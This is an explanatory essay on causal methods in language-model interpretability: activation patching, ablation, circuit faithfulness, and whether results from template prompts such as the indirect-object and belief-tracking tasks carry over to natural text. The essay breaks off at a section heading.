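# Synthetic prompts in the causal analysis of language models, and how far the results carry over to natural text

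## How causal experiments on language models work

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word or word-piece that could come next. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain, in steps a person can follow, how the network arrives at these probabilities. Their main tool is the causal experiment, in which they alter something inside the network while it runs and observe how the output changes. They mostly use short prompts generated from a template, a sentence frame with slots for names or objects, because the experiments need pairs of inputs that differ in one chosen respect. But people use language models on emails, program code and encyclopaedia articles, and results from templates may not hold for such text.

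The language models in these experiments are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), whose neurons work on each position separately. Heads and neurons add their results to the vector at each position, and the running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the network converts the total at the last position into a score, called a logit, for each item in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. Any value the network computes along the way is called an activation. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which is used in many of these experiments, has 12 layers with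 12 attention heads each.

The example throughout is the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", for which the correct next word is "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced this task, called indirect object identification. Researchers still use it as a test bed, for instance in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

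### Patching and ablation

Suppose a researcher wants to know where GPT-2 small represents the fact that John, not Mary, is the name that occurs twice in a sentence. One way to look is with a probe, a small classifier trained to read the fact off the network's activations. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the field relied on probes for years before it turned to causal tests. A successful probe shows that an activation holds enough information for the classifier to recover the fact, but not that any later part of the network uses it. The vector at the last token may carry the sentence's language, its topic and the names so far, yet later layers may not use most of this information in choosing between Mary and John. To find out whether they use it, the researcher has to change the activation and see whether the answer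 changes.

Activation patching, also known as interchange intervention, does this with a value from another input. *PatchLens* (2026) describes it as using two prompts and three forward passes, each a single run of the network from input to output. In the original run, the researcher gives the network the example prompt and measures how much higher it scores "Mary" than "John" as the next word. In the counterfactual run, the researcher saves the activations from a second prompt that differs in the property under study. Here that prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the answer is John. In the patched run, the researcher gives the network the original prompt again but replaces the activation at one chosen place, such as the output of a single attention head at the last token, with the saved value. Everything after that point runs as normal. If the scores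 shift towards John, the activation carried information that distinguishes the two prompts and that the rest of the network uses.

The usual measure of preference is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which is positive when Mary is more probable. Over 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues found a mean of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of cases, but gave the right name an average probability of only 49%, since other words could also follow. *For What Reason?* (2026), a study of how models encode causation and antithesis, uses the same kind of difference between "able" and "unable". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust this metric the most. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, so their contributions to the logit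 difference also roughly add up, and a component that raises both names' logits equally has no effect on it. They also warn that a patch that merely damages the network tends to pull the two logits together, which looks like a real but partial effect if the logit difference is the only metric used.

Patching can have large effects. Wang and colleagues took the output of four attention heads from prompts in which the two people had swapped roles, as in the Mary version above, and inserted it into runs on the original prompts. The average logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16. The network now favoured John almost as strongly as it had favoured Mary, even though Mary was still the correct answer for the input text.

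Varying the counterfactual prompt shows what information those heads carry. If this second prompt keeps John as the repeated name but reverses the order of the opening pair ("Mary and John"), the patch gives −0.99. If it puts unrelated names in the same positions, the patch gives 2.45. So the four heads pass on both where the repeated name first occurred and which name it is, and the position counts for more. A patch picks up only what differs between the two prompts, so it misses anything they share, such as the fact that the next word should be a name.

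The direction of the patch also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of an output that depends on two components, A and B. If the output needs both, inserting a counterfactual value into either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one in an already broken run has no effect. If either one is enough, restoring one repairs the behaviour, but breaking one has no effect. A null result in one direction is therefore weak evidence that a component plays no role.

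Ablation removes information from an activation without substituting competing information. The crudest version sets the activation to zero, which may disrupt later components that depend on its usual level. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zero ablation and preferred mean ablation, which substitutes the average activation over a reference set of prompts. This removes only the information that varies across the set. Every task prompt repeats a name, so an average over those prompts would have preserved the fact that a name occurs twice. They instead averaged over prompts with three unrelated names, separately for each template so that a given position always had the same grammatical role.

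### The indirect-object circuit

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers propose is responsible for some behaviour. For the John-and-Mary task, Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads. They described its computation as a three-step algorithm: find all the names so far (John, Mary, John), remove any name that occurs more than once (John), and output the remaining name (Mary).

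They sorted the heads into seven types. Previous Token Heads copy information about the first "John" to the word after it. Induction Heads attend from the second "John" to that following word, which provides the information that the name has appeared before, and where. Duplicate Token Heads get the same information directly, by attending from the second "John" to the first. S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject) are the four heads in the patch above. At the last word of the prompt, they use this information to make later heads attend less to "John". Name Mover Heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Negative Name Mover Heads do the same with the sign reversed, which lowers the score of the name they attend to. Backup Name Mover Heads copy little to the output until the Name Mover Heads are ablated, and then take over their role.

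The phrase "in the wild" in the paper's title describes the model better than the prompts. GPT-2 small learned the behaviour from ordinary training text, and nobody built it to do this task. But every prompt in the dataset came from one of 15 templates, with slots filled from 100 English first names and from hand-made lists of 20 common words each for places and objects.

### Scoring a circuit and an algorithm

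To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and compare what is left with the full model. Faithfulness is the closeness of the match. Wang and colleagues' circuit lost 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, and so kept 87% of its performance. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, regenerated prompts of the original kind and got a ratio of 0.895. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, also subtract what the model scores with nothing intact:

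faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference, N the full network, C the circuit and ∅ the network with every component ablated. A value of 1 is a perfect match. Values above 1 are possible but not better, because a circuit that leaves out the Negative Name Movers may outscore the full network while describing it less well. Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers have used "faithfulness" both for how well a circuit performs and for how closely it resembles the network, so they split it into two metrics.

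A circuit can be faithful and still leave out parts that the model can use. Wang and colleagues checked for this by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and comparing their scores again. The scores were similar when the heads were chosen at random. Wang and colleagues still report that the circuit fails this test, because a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal made the scores differ by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

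Everything outside the circuit is an awkward notion when the candidate is a single head. Yao and colleagues therefore use two scores that intervene on the candidate itself. Let G be the average logit difference on the original prompts and G′ the same difference, with the answers in the same order, on the counterfactual prompts. Let A be the value on the original prompts after mean ablation of the candidate, and P the value after patching it from the counterfactual. Then

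necessity = (G − A) / G

sufficiency = (G − P) / (G − G′)

Necessity is the share of the behaviour that disappears when components are ablated, and sufficiency is how far patching them moves the output towards the counterfactual answer. One experiment tested number agreement, where "The key to the cabinet" calls for "is" and "The keys to the cabinet" for "are", and isolated 18 neurons and one attention head in the model Pythia-1b. Ablating these reduced the difference between the scores for the two verbs from 3.48 to 0.76, a necessity of 78%. Patching them moved the difference to −2.29, a sufficiency of 83%, since a complete switch would have reached −3.48. The same calculation gives the four S-Inhibition Heads a sufficiency of about 95%, assuming by symmetry that the role-swapped prompts score −3.55.

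When ablating a component has little effect, the result is hard to interpret. Ablating all the Name Mover Heads lowers the logit difference by only 5%, even though these heads normally copy "Mary" to the output, because the Backup Name Mover Heads take over the copying.

These scores show that certain components matter, but they don't test the three-step algorithm. A circuit could do well on all of them even if the description of what it computes were wrong. To test the description, we have to make it precise enough to yield predictions. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, define a causal model as a set of variables and a rule for each that determines its value from the values of the others. A small causal model of the running example might have a variable R for the position of the repeated name in the opening pair, and a rule that outputs the other name. The repeated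 name, John, comes first, so R is 1 and the output is Mary. If we replace this value of R with the one from a prompt about Alice and Bob in which Bob, the second name, is repeated, R becomes 2 and the causal model outputs John.

The same operation on the network means choosing activations that are supposed to hold R and patching them from the same Alice-and-Bob prompt. If the causal model is right, the network should now prefer John as well. One of Wang and colleagues' patches has just this form, with unrelated names and the position reversed, and the average logit difference came out at −1.96, in favour of John. To turn such agreement into a score, researchers run many matched pairs and count:

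interchange intervention accuracy = interventions with the same output in both / interventions tried

Mueller and colleagues apply this to addition. If a network adds by carrying the one, patching the carry value from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried, into 17 + 25 should change the answer from 42 to 32. In Llama-3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the best candidate location for the carry reached 66%. Either the network does not add in exactly this way, or the methods they tried missed the right location.

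### Synthetic and natural

A synthetic prompt (or controlled input) is text that a researcher writes or generates so that chosen properties vary and the rest stay fixed. The model that receives it may be an ordinary language model. Synthetic prompts differ from synthetic tasks, on which researchers train a toy model from scratch using only artificial, template-like data. One example is a small transformer trained only on modular addition.

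Using synthetic prompts is different from using a model with a known mechanism. Geiger and colleagues set the weights of a small network by hand to decide whether two pairs of shapes are both matching or both mismatched, so they knew which algorithm it ran. Mueller and colleagues trained a model to contain a known circuit for the indirect-object task, then tested whether discovery methods could find it. The best method scored 0.81, where 1 is perfect recovery and 0.5 is chance. Such models are useful for checking methods because the right answer is known, but they don't show how GPT-2 processes a news story.

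A natural input is text that someone produced for a purpose other than the experiment. Templates yield grammatical sentences, but some inputs are further from ordinary language. For example, Wang and colleagues checked their Induction Heads on strings of 100 random tokens, each string repeated once. Other inputs fall between templates and natural text. A researcher might ask a language model for a short story in which one character hands another a drink, and cut it off before the recipient's name. The wording is more varied than a template's and isn't the researcher's own, but the story exists only for the experiment.

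Edited corpus text is closer to natural text. Yao and colleagues collected 80 sentences from WikiText, a corpus of Wikipedia articles, including one that begins "The origins of Imagism are". They changed past-tense verbs to the present where necessary and wrote a partner for each sentence, in this case "The origin of Imagism is". Each pair therefore combines a nearly natural sentence with a controlled input. Mueller and colleagues' benchmark similarly takes school science questions from an existing set and creates counterfactuals by reordering or relabeling the answer options by rule. Only an unedited corpus passage is fully natural, but it has no matching version with just one property changed.

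## Why these experiments use constructed prompts

Researchers could patch activations from one Wikipedia article into another. They usually write their own prompts instead, and their reasons fit together into an argument:

1. A patch identifies a variable only if the two inputs differ in that variable.
2. Rival hypotheses about what an activation holds must predict different outputs after the patch.
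3. The patch must swap activations between positions that play the same role in both inputs, which is easiest when the tokens line up one for one.
4. The researcher must know the correct answer, and the model must normally give it.
5. Existing texts and benchmarks rarely meet all four conditions.

So researchers usually have to construct the prompts for these experiments. The premises, if true, support this conclusion well enough. The most serious objections are to premises 1 and 5.

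### What a patch can tell apart

A patch picks up only what differs between the two prompts, as in the John-and-Mary experiments, so the choice of the second prompt determines which variable the experiment can find. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, uses different kinds of counterfactual prompts for the same task. Some swap the symbol of the correct option, and others swap its content. A patch from a symbol-swapped prompt can pick up which letter goes with the right answer, while a patch from a content-swapped prompt can pick up which answer is right. Mueller and colleagues hold that the counterfactual input largely defines the task, and they choose one in advance for every item in their benchmark.

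Premise 1 is a weak requirement, though. Two Wikipedia articles easily meet it because they differ in almost every variable a researcher might care about. But a patch between them transfers many differences at once, any of which could explain a change in the output. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls patching most informative when the two inputs differ in a controlled way. How much control is enough depends on which explanations the researcher needs to rule out, and premise 2 addresses this.

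In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, for example, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied how a model keeps track of what the characters in a story believe, an ability that psychologists call theory of mind. They built a dataset, CausalToM, from a simple story template. In a busy restaurant, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model answers a question about what one of them believes is in one of the containers. The researchers vary the names, containers and drinks by drawing from lists of 103 characters, 21 objects and 23 contents.

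The stories come in two settings. In the no-visibility setting, neither character knows what the other does, so the right answer to "What does Bob believe the cup contains?" is "unknown". In the explicit-visibility setting, extra sentences state who can observe whom. If Bob can observe Carla, the right answer becomes "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues proposed a causal model for the no-visibility stories. It gives every character, container and drink an ordering ID, which marks it as the first or second of its kind. When the question is what Carla believes the cup contains, the causal model first determines that the answer is the second drink, then uses this result to look up the word "coffee". The researchers compare this lookup to following a pointer in a computer program, where one piece of memory stores the location of another. If the language model works in the same way, its activation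 at the last token of the prompt (the colon after "Answer") should first hold a pointer to the second drink and, some layers later, the word "coffee".

To test this, they paired each story with a counterfactual that reverses the order of the characters and containers and brings in new drinks. Now Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea, and then Bob fills his bottle with some other new drink. The question is still about Carla's cup, but the answer is "tea", and tea is the first drink in its story where coffee was the second. The researchers copied the residual stream vector at the colon from the counterfactual run into the original run, one layer at a time. The answer after the patch depends on what the vector holds:

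| What the vector at the colon holds | Answer after the patch |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet that bears on the answer | coffee |
| The names in the question (Carla, cup) | coffee |
| A pointer to the right drink (first or second) | beer |
| The right drink itself | tea |

In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, patches at layers 34 to 52 consistently gave "beer". Patches after layer 56 gave "tea" in all 80 cases.

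"Beer" is the more surprising result because it is the right answer in neither run. The counterfactual story doesn't contain the word, so the patch cannot have copied it from there. The patch must have copied something that the later layers use to find the first drink in the original story. General damage to the network might occasionally produce "beer", but hardly this regularly. "Tea" doesn't occur in the original story, so after layer 56 the vector must hold the drink itself. The model apparently uses this pointer to retrieve the drink between layers 52 and 56.

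The two stories differ in the order of the characters, the order of the containers and both drinks, so they are not a minimal pair. The experiment is still informative because the explanations being compared predict different words. If the counterfactual had reused the old drinks, so that Carla came first and filled her cup with beer, the pair would have had fewer differences but made a worse test. A pointer to the first drink and the drink itself would both have given "beer", so the experiment could not have distinguished them.

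An arbitrary pair of natural texts would not work for this test. Suppose we take two encyclopaedia passages, each cut off before a noun, and patch the last-token vector from the second into the first. If the output changes to the noun that completes the second passage, the vector probably held something close to the noun itself. But the pointer hypothesis gives no definite prediction unless each passage has a set of candidate answers in a definite order, with the right one in a different place in each. If the patch produced some third word, it could reflect the topic, the grammar, the style or plain damage, and we would have no causal model from which to predict the word. The passages need not share any wording, however. Prakash and colleagues got similar results from pairs of unrelated stories in BigToM, an existing benchmark, because these also have ordered candidate answers.

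Control also makes null results easier to interpret. In the explicit-visibility setting, the researchers patched from a story in which one character can see the other into a story where the answer is "unknown", and checked whether the model now named the drink. Patching the sentence about who sees whom had this effect between layers 10 and 23, and patching the question and answer tokens had it after layer 31. At the layers in between, neither patch worked alone, but patching both places together did. Prakash and colleagues explain that by layer 24 the model has made two copies of a marker, one at the visibility sentence and one at the question, and the two must match, so replacing only one copy fails. With less closely matched texts, a failure at these layers could have had many causes.

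### Matching positions and known answers

The patch in the coffee story copies a vector from one colon to another. Both colons end the same question, so the model performs the same task at each. Premise 3 is meant to prevent patches between positions that normally hold different kinds of information. If the researchers had patched the vector at "cup" into the position of "believe", the later layers would have received information not normally present there, and a change in the answer would mean little.

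Templates make prompts easy to match. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026), a study of models that judge whether a combination of image and text is safe, keeps the image fixed and changes a single word of the prompt. Each token can draw only on earlier ones, so all activations before the changed word are identical in the two runs, and the researchers leave those positions out. Models split words into tokens differently, so the researchers still had to check for each model whether an item was suitable for patching at a single token. The example in *PatchLens*, by contrast, pairs "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "The Colosseum is in". Because the names have different numbers of words, the prompts match only from the end of the name onwards.

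One-for-one alignment is convenient but not necessary. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) uses prompts of different lengths, holds the model's response fixed, and matches activations by their position in the response. Patching two sets of response tokens together recovered 16.2% of the difference between the output distributions in one model and 19.3% in another. These effects are modest, but the experiment doesn't show that looser alignment is the cause, because the researchers patched only some of the tokens. Premise 3 strictly requires only a matching role, which natural texts can have if they share a format, such as a question and an answer. Two paragraphs of free-form prose usually have no matching positions beyond their last tokens.

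Premise 4 concerns the baseline. If the model answered "coffee" only half the time before the patch, a "beer" afterwards might be one of its ordinary mistakes. Prakash and colleagues therefore ran each experiment on 80 samples that the model answers correctly. They also selected models for accuracy, and only three of the 15 they tested exceeded 80% in both settings: Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Llama-2-7b got about 1% right. When the researchers added a third character, container and drink, none of the three models could reliably solve the visibility stories, so patching on those stories would not have been informative. They could still test the no-visibility stories, where Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct showed the same mechanism, but this result may not extend to much longer lists of entities.

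Patching does not strictly require correct answers. It requires a stable output and a definite expectation of how that output will change. A researcher who wants to explain an error could use prompts on which the model reliably gives the same wrong answer, together with a causal model that predicts the error. Correct answers are the convenient way to meet both requirements, but the results then describe only how the model computes when it succeeds, on stories simple enough that it nearly always does.

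### Why existing material falls short

Prakash and colleagues built CausalToM because most existing theory-of-mind benchmarks are still too hard for the models, and most lack the counterfactual pairs that patching requires. BigToM was the only one they found that met both demands, but its stories are hard to change in small ways. In one story, a character opens a gate to release flood water. If a researcher changes the story so that the gate stays shut, the rest no longer makes sense. The parts of a CausalToM story are independent, so what Carla puts in her cup can change without affecting Bob's bottle.

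The flood story illustrates a general problem with ordinary text, which is coherent because its parts depend on one another. Changing one fact in a news report makes several later sentences false or pointless. The input is incoherent if the researcher leaves those sentences in, and the two versions differ in many places if the researcher fixes them. A template avoids this problem because few of its parts depend on one another.

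### Words the model has never seen

Constructed prompts can also contain words that don't exist. A model that correctly continues "The dogs" with "are" may have a general representation of plural nouns, or it may have stored that "dogs" often comes before "are". Real nouns don't separate these explanations well, because almost all of them appeared next to verbs in the model's training data. Searching a corpus for rarer nouns wouldn't help, since the model may have trained on the same corpus.

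Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, dealt with this by adding two new words, written [wug] and [wugs], to the vocabulary of models that accept images as well as text. Each word's vector starts as random noise centred on the average vector of 28 singular nouns and their plurals, so it favours neither singular nor plural. The researchers then trained only these two vectors. The model treats each new word as a single unit and has no access to its spelling, so the final "s" can't indicate that [wugs] is plural.

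In one condition, the model learned the words from pictures of an imaginary creature. A picture of one creature had the caption "Look at the [wug]" and a picture of two had "Look at the [wugs]". The captions differed only in the new word, so the text did not indicate which word was plural. In the other condition, the model learned from sentences without pictures, and these did indicate the number ("One [wug]", "Several [wugs]"). The test sentences began with a phrase like "The tiny [wugs] near the tree" and continued with a singular or plural verb, with up to three distracting nouns of the opposite number between the new word and the verb.

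Both Qwen3-VL models, with 2 and 4 billion parameters, chose the right verb more often than the 50% expected from guessing in both conditions, whatever the number of distracting nouns. The smaller model got 74.4% right after learning from pictures, compared with 67.4% when the pictures showed a different creature and 69.5% when they showed pink blobs. Accuracy was clearly higher with real nouns, so familiarity with particular words may well help, although 30 training examples are also very few compared with how often the model has seen "dogs".

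The last experiment matters most for causal analysis. Before adding the new words, Studdiford and Misra had found interventions that switch the model between singular and plural verbs in sentences with real nouns. One method learns a single direction in the residual stream. Swapping the values along it between a singular and a plural sentence changes which verb the model prefers. Studdiford and Misra then applied the same interventions, without adjustment, to sentences about [wug] and [wugs]. All four methods still generally shifted the model toward the intended verb form, with no significant difference between nouns learned from pictures and nouns learned from text (p = 0.65).

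The interventions worked even on a noun whose captions never linked it to a plural verb. They should have failed there if they only disturbed stored pairings such as "dogs" with "are", so this is good evidence that they act on something more general than word pairs. But the new nouns appeared in the same template as the real ones, so the experiment does not show whether the interventions would work in other kinds of sentence.

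### An edit changes more than one thing

The strongest objection to the argument is to premise 1. Researchers speak of changing one variable, but they do so by changing words, and no change of words affects only one variable. Replacing "he" with "she" in a medical case changes the patient's gender, but also which tokens the model receives, how common they are and what usually follows them. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) uses a term from causal inference, compound treatment, for an intervention that combines the intended change with others. The question "what is the effect of gender on the output?" then has no single answer, because different ways of expressing gender may have different effects.

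This problem occurs in practice. In one experiment, swapping the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions changed DeepSeek-R1's answer in 14.9% of cases. Paraphrasing one sentence of each question changed the answer in 14.1% of cases. The difference is not statistically significant, so the first result alone is weak evidence of gender bias.

Yang and colleagues therefore propose to compare every targeted edit with a harmless one. Their main baseline is a paraphrase that changes about the same share of tokens as the targeted edit. The shares need to match because heavier paraphrasing can change more answers. On one task, the rate of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the share of tokens changed by the paraphrase rose from 5% to 60%. A simpler baseline adds an irrelevant sentence to the start of the prompt, such as one saying that a family member came along to the appointment. Yang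 and colleagues used the matched paraphrases to re-examine an earlier study, which had reported that changes of gender and style affect models' medical decisions. Only 5 of 120 tests remained significant, all of them for one kind of stylistic change in the smaller of two models.

Some effects remain after comparison with the paraphrase baseline. When the researchers swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?", the answer changed in 87% of cases for the smaller model and 96% for the larger. They also found a small but clear gender effect when a model had to guess from a biography whether someone was a professor or a nurse. A paraphrase written by a model may also change the meaning, which would make the test too strict. Yang and colleagues therefore take a null result to mean that the test couldn't distinguish the edit from a paraphrase, not necessarily that the edit had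 no effect.

All these experiments compare outputs without patching activations, but the same objection applies to patching. When a researcher replaces "John" with "Mary" as the giver of the drink, the patched activation reflects which name occurs twice, but it may also reflect the length, frequency and gender of the names.

This problem is no worse for templates than for natural text, where two inputs differ in far more ways and nobody has listed the differences. Templates also make it easy to vary the wording and check that an effect is stable, which is one of the remedies that Yang and colleagues take from the causal inference literature. When the slots are filled from a hundred first names, the peculiarities of any one name tend to average out. A researcher can also use Yang and colleagues' baseline, patching in activations from a reworded story with the same answer. If this changes the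 output nearly as often as the real patch does, the real patch provides very little evidence. *From Approximation to Emergence* also recommends patching in unrelated states as a control and testing on families of prompts that were not used to find the circuit.

I think premise 2 provides the best reply. General sensitivity to wording can explain why an answer changes, but not why it changes to the particular word the researcher named in advance. Paraphrasing a story about beer and coffee might occasionally cause an error, but it would not make the model output "beer" at layers 34 to 52 and "tea" after layer 56. The more specific the predicted output, the less likely it is that incidental features of the edit would produce it.

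This reply only partly answers the objection. Some incidental features predict the same output as the variable of interest, and more prompts from the same template can't separate them from that variable. The no-visibility stories all come from one template, in which the first drink always appears in the same slot of the same sentence. A pointer to "the first drink" and a pointer to "the drink in that slot" would both give "beer". To separate them, the researcher has to change the template or use different stories.

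### Edited and model-written counterfactuals

Another objection to premise 5 is that even if suitable pairs don't occur naturally, people can make them by editing natural text, and have done so for years. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to rewrite each of 2,299 OpenTable restaurant reviews as if one aspect of the visit had been different and everything else the same. A toy example in the paper praises the lobster and the decor but complains about a rude waiter. In one edited version the lobster is terrible, and in another the waiter is friendly. The result was 15,089 texts, and five other crowdworkers checked every edit. The effect of, say, food quality on a model that rates reviews is then the difference between its outputs on the edited and the original review.

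However, Abraham and colleagues also support premise 5. They built the dataset because pairs of this kind are "normally not observed". The obvious alternative is to match unedited reviews by their labels, such as two that agree on service, noise and ambience but differ on food. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) uses such matches as approximate counterfactuals, alongside the human edits. Both texts in a matched pair are natural, but they describe different visits and share no wording, so the compound treatment is about as large as it could be.

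Human edits have problems too. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) point out that the annotator only guesses what the customer would have written if the food had been bad. The edited review is therefore an approximation, and so is any effect measured with it. They instead specify the whole process that generates the text. They write down a causal model, for instance of how a job applicant's characteristics depend on one another, and have a language model turn each set of values into a document. To get the counterfactual, they change one value, let the change affect whatever depends on it, keep all the random inputs fixed and generate the document again. The counterfactual is exact within this process, but the original is now synthetic as well, which is why they call their pairs "silver" rather than gold.

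Language models can also edit existing material directly, which is much cheaper than hiring people. How good are the results? Several recent studies report human checks:

- *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) had a language model introduce errors into scientific papers. Three postgraduate researchers found that 90.2% of the edits damaged the argument as intended and 91.3% were plausible, but only 79.4% were minimal.
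- *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) had a model add a change of circumstances to test questions so that a different answer became the best one. Two annotators examined 88 of the 351 items, with a third person settling disagreements, and 83 of the 88 (94.3%) turned out to be valid.

Other studies rely on automatic scores, which are harder to interpret. *iFlip* (2026) measures how often an edit changes the studied model's prediction, how similar the two texts are, and how fluent the new one is. The first score is hard to use in causal analysis because an edit counts as a success if it changes the prediction without changing the intended property, and as a failure if it changes the property but not the prediction. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) comes closer to the check that premise 1 requires, because it tests whether the sentiment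 about the target aspect changes while the sentiment about all other aspects stays the same. Most of its quality scores cover only the edits that survive filtering, so they have to be read together with the share that survives.

For patching, the 79.4% is the most worrying figure, because an edit can be valid and plausible and still change more than it should, and unintended changes are the hardest to spot. *RATE* (2024), which measures how features of a response affect the score it gets from an automatic grader, notes that reading through a sample of rewrites is a poor way to detect shifts in grammar or tone. It therefore has the model rewrite each text twice, first to change the feature and then to change it back, and compares the two rewrites. Both contain changes typical of the rewriting model, so these should largely cancel out. *VoirDire* (2026), which deals with biases in language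 models that act as judges, accepts that some faulty rewrites will pass any check. It derives a bound on the damage they do, which is small as long as the unintended changes are small relative to the intended one. A patching study could use the same reasoning, but it would need an estimate of how large the unintended changes are.

These methods weaken premise 5 but don't refute it. They show that researchers can obtain many natural texts with reasonably controlled partners, at least for sentiment and a few other properties. But the checks on these pairs address premise 1, that the right thing changed and nothing else did. Nobody designed the pairs to separate hypotheses about internal computation. If the food in a review goes from good to bad and a patch lowers the predicted rating, the activation might hold the quality of the food, the tone of the review or the rating, and all three hypotheses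 predict the same change. To distinguish them on a real review, a researcher would have to write a partner in which food, tone and rating don't all change together, much as Prakash and colleagues did with the drinks.

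## What a result on one set of prompts claims

When Wang and colleagues patched the four S-Inhibition Heads, GPT-2 small's preference switched from Mary to John. This result is an average over prompts from their templates, and a different mix of prompts might have given a different average. Every patching score depends on an input population, which is the set of inputs the researcher averages over and how often each one occurs.

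A study's estimand is the quantity it sets out to measure. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the quantity that would answer the question if we could compute it exactly. For the S-Inhibition patch, the estimand is the mean change in the logit difference when the heads' outputs come from the role-swapped prompt, taken over all the prompts these templates can produce. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) calls the quantity that patching estimates the natural indirect effect, a term from causal mediation analysis. This is the change in the output when the input stays the same and one intermediate value is set to what it would have been under a different input.

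Internal validity is whether a study's conclusion is correct for the population it studied. The patching result would lack internal validity if general damage to the network caused the change, which is unlikely because the preference reversed instead of just weakening. External validity is whether the conclusion also holds for another population, such as scenes from novels in which someone hands over a drink. A million more prompts from the same templates would make the average more precise, but would not provide more evidence about novels.

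It is easy to slide from the measured effect to broader claims:

1. Patching these heads changes the answer on these prompts.
2. It changes the answer on all prompts of the task, whatever their wording.
3. The same heads do the same job in other text.
4. The model uses the same algorithm in other text, perhaps with other heads.

Wang and colleagues measured the effect only on their own prompts. To extend the result to the whole task, we would have to decide which prompts belong to it. "Mary was thirsty, so John gave a drink to" might belong, but no name in it occurs twice, so an algorithm that removes the repeated name has nothing to remove.

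When two sets of prompts yield different circuits, the model may still be using the same algorithm on both, so a claim about the algorithm can carry over even if a claim about particular heads does not. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a task of copying a sequence of tokens. The sequences were divided into four bands by how often their tokens occur in the training data, plus a control set. The circuits differed between bands, but connections found in only one band generally worked in the others too. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance, and patching between bands confirmed that the internal representations were interchangeable. Repeated searches within a single band suggested that the search method picks one of many equally good circuits.

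Changing token frequency is a mild change, however. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) compares differently worded prompts for the same task and concludes that models rely on different circuits for different templates. Little overlap between the circuits would support the conclusion that the components differ, but we would need to patch between templates to know whether the algorithm also differs.

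### The causal ladder

Joshi and colleagues sort claims about a model's internals using computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, whose three rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one. Their main example is refusal, when a chat model declines a harmful request. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to comply anyway.

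| Rung | Question | What a positive result supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go together with refusal? | Refusal can be decoded from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does replacing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
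| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where a jailbreak worked, what change to the activations would have caused a refusal? | This change would have caused a refusal in this run | The same change works on other inputs |

Patching and ablation belong on the second rung of the causal ladder. If ablating a circuit changes the model's behaviour, Joshi and colleagues accept that this kind of ablation has this effect on the prompts evaluated, but not that the researcher has found *the* circuit, since another set of components might do equally well. In their example of patching a single attention head in the indirect-object task, a large effect would show that intervening on the head changes the behaviour under the tested conditions. To claim the same for all similar prompts, the researcher would need a separate argument that the finding is transportable, meaning that it remains valid in the new setting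 (sometimes after reweighting).

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers and found that 53.5% of those they could score used language that admits a stronger reading than the method supports. In a typical case, a paper reports a patching result as what a component "encodes". The figure is rough, because language models did most of the annotation and claims were scored on their literal wording. Some of that wording is conventional. For example, "the circuit" may mean only the one the researchers found. When Joshi and colleagues stopped counting such phrases, the share fell to 47%. They stress that their count concerns wording and is not evidence that the findings are wrong.

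Their argument is less convincing on the third rung. They hold that patching cannot establish that a component was necessary on a particular prompt, because a counterfactual claim requires a model of the unobserved factors behind that run. This is an obstacle in medicine, where nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated, but a researcher can run the same prompt with and without a head ablated. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, points out that the input and the intervention together determine the network's activations and output. No unobserved factors remain, at least for questions about activations. The obstacle remains for questions about a concept such as honesty, because the researcher has to assume which activations represent it.

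A counterfactual result concerns one prompt. Moving up the causal ladder strengthens a claim about the inputs tested but doesn't extend it to other inputs.

### Stating the assumptions and the population

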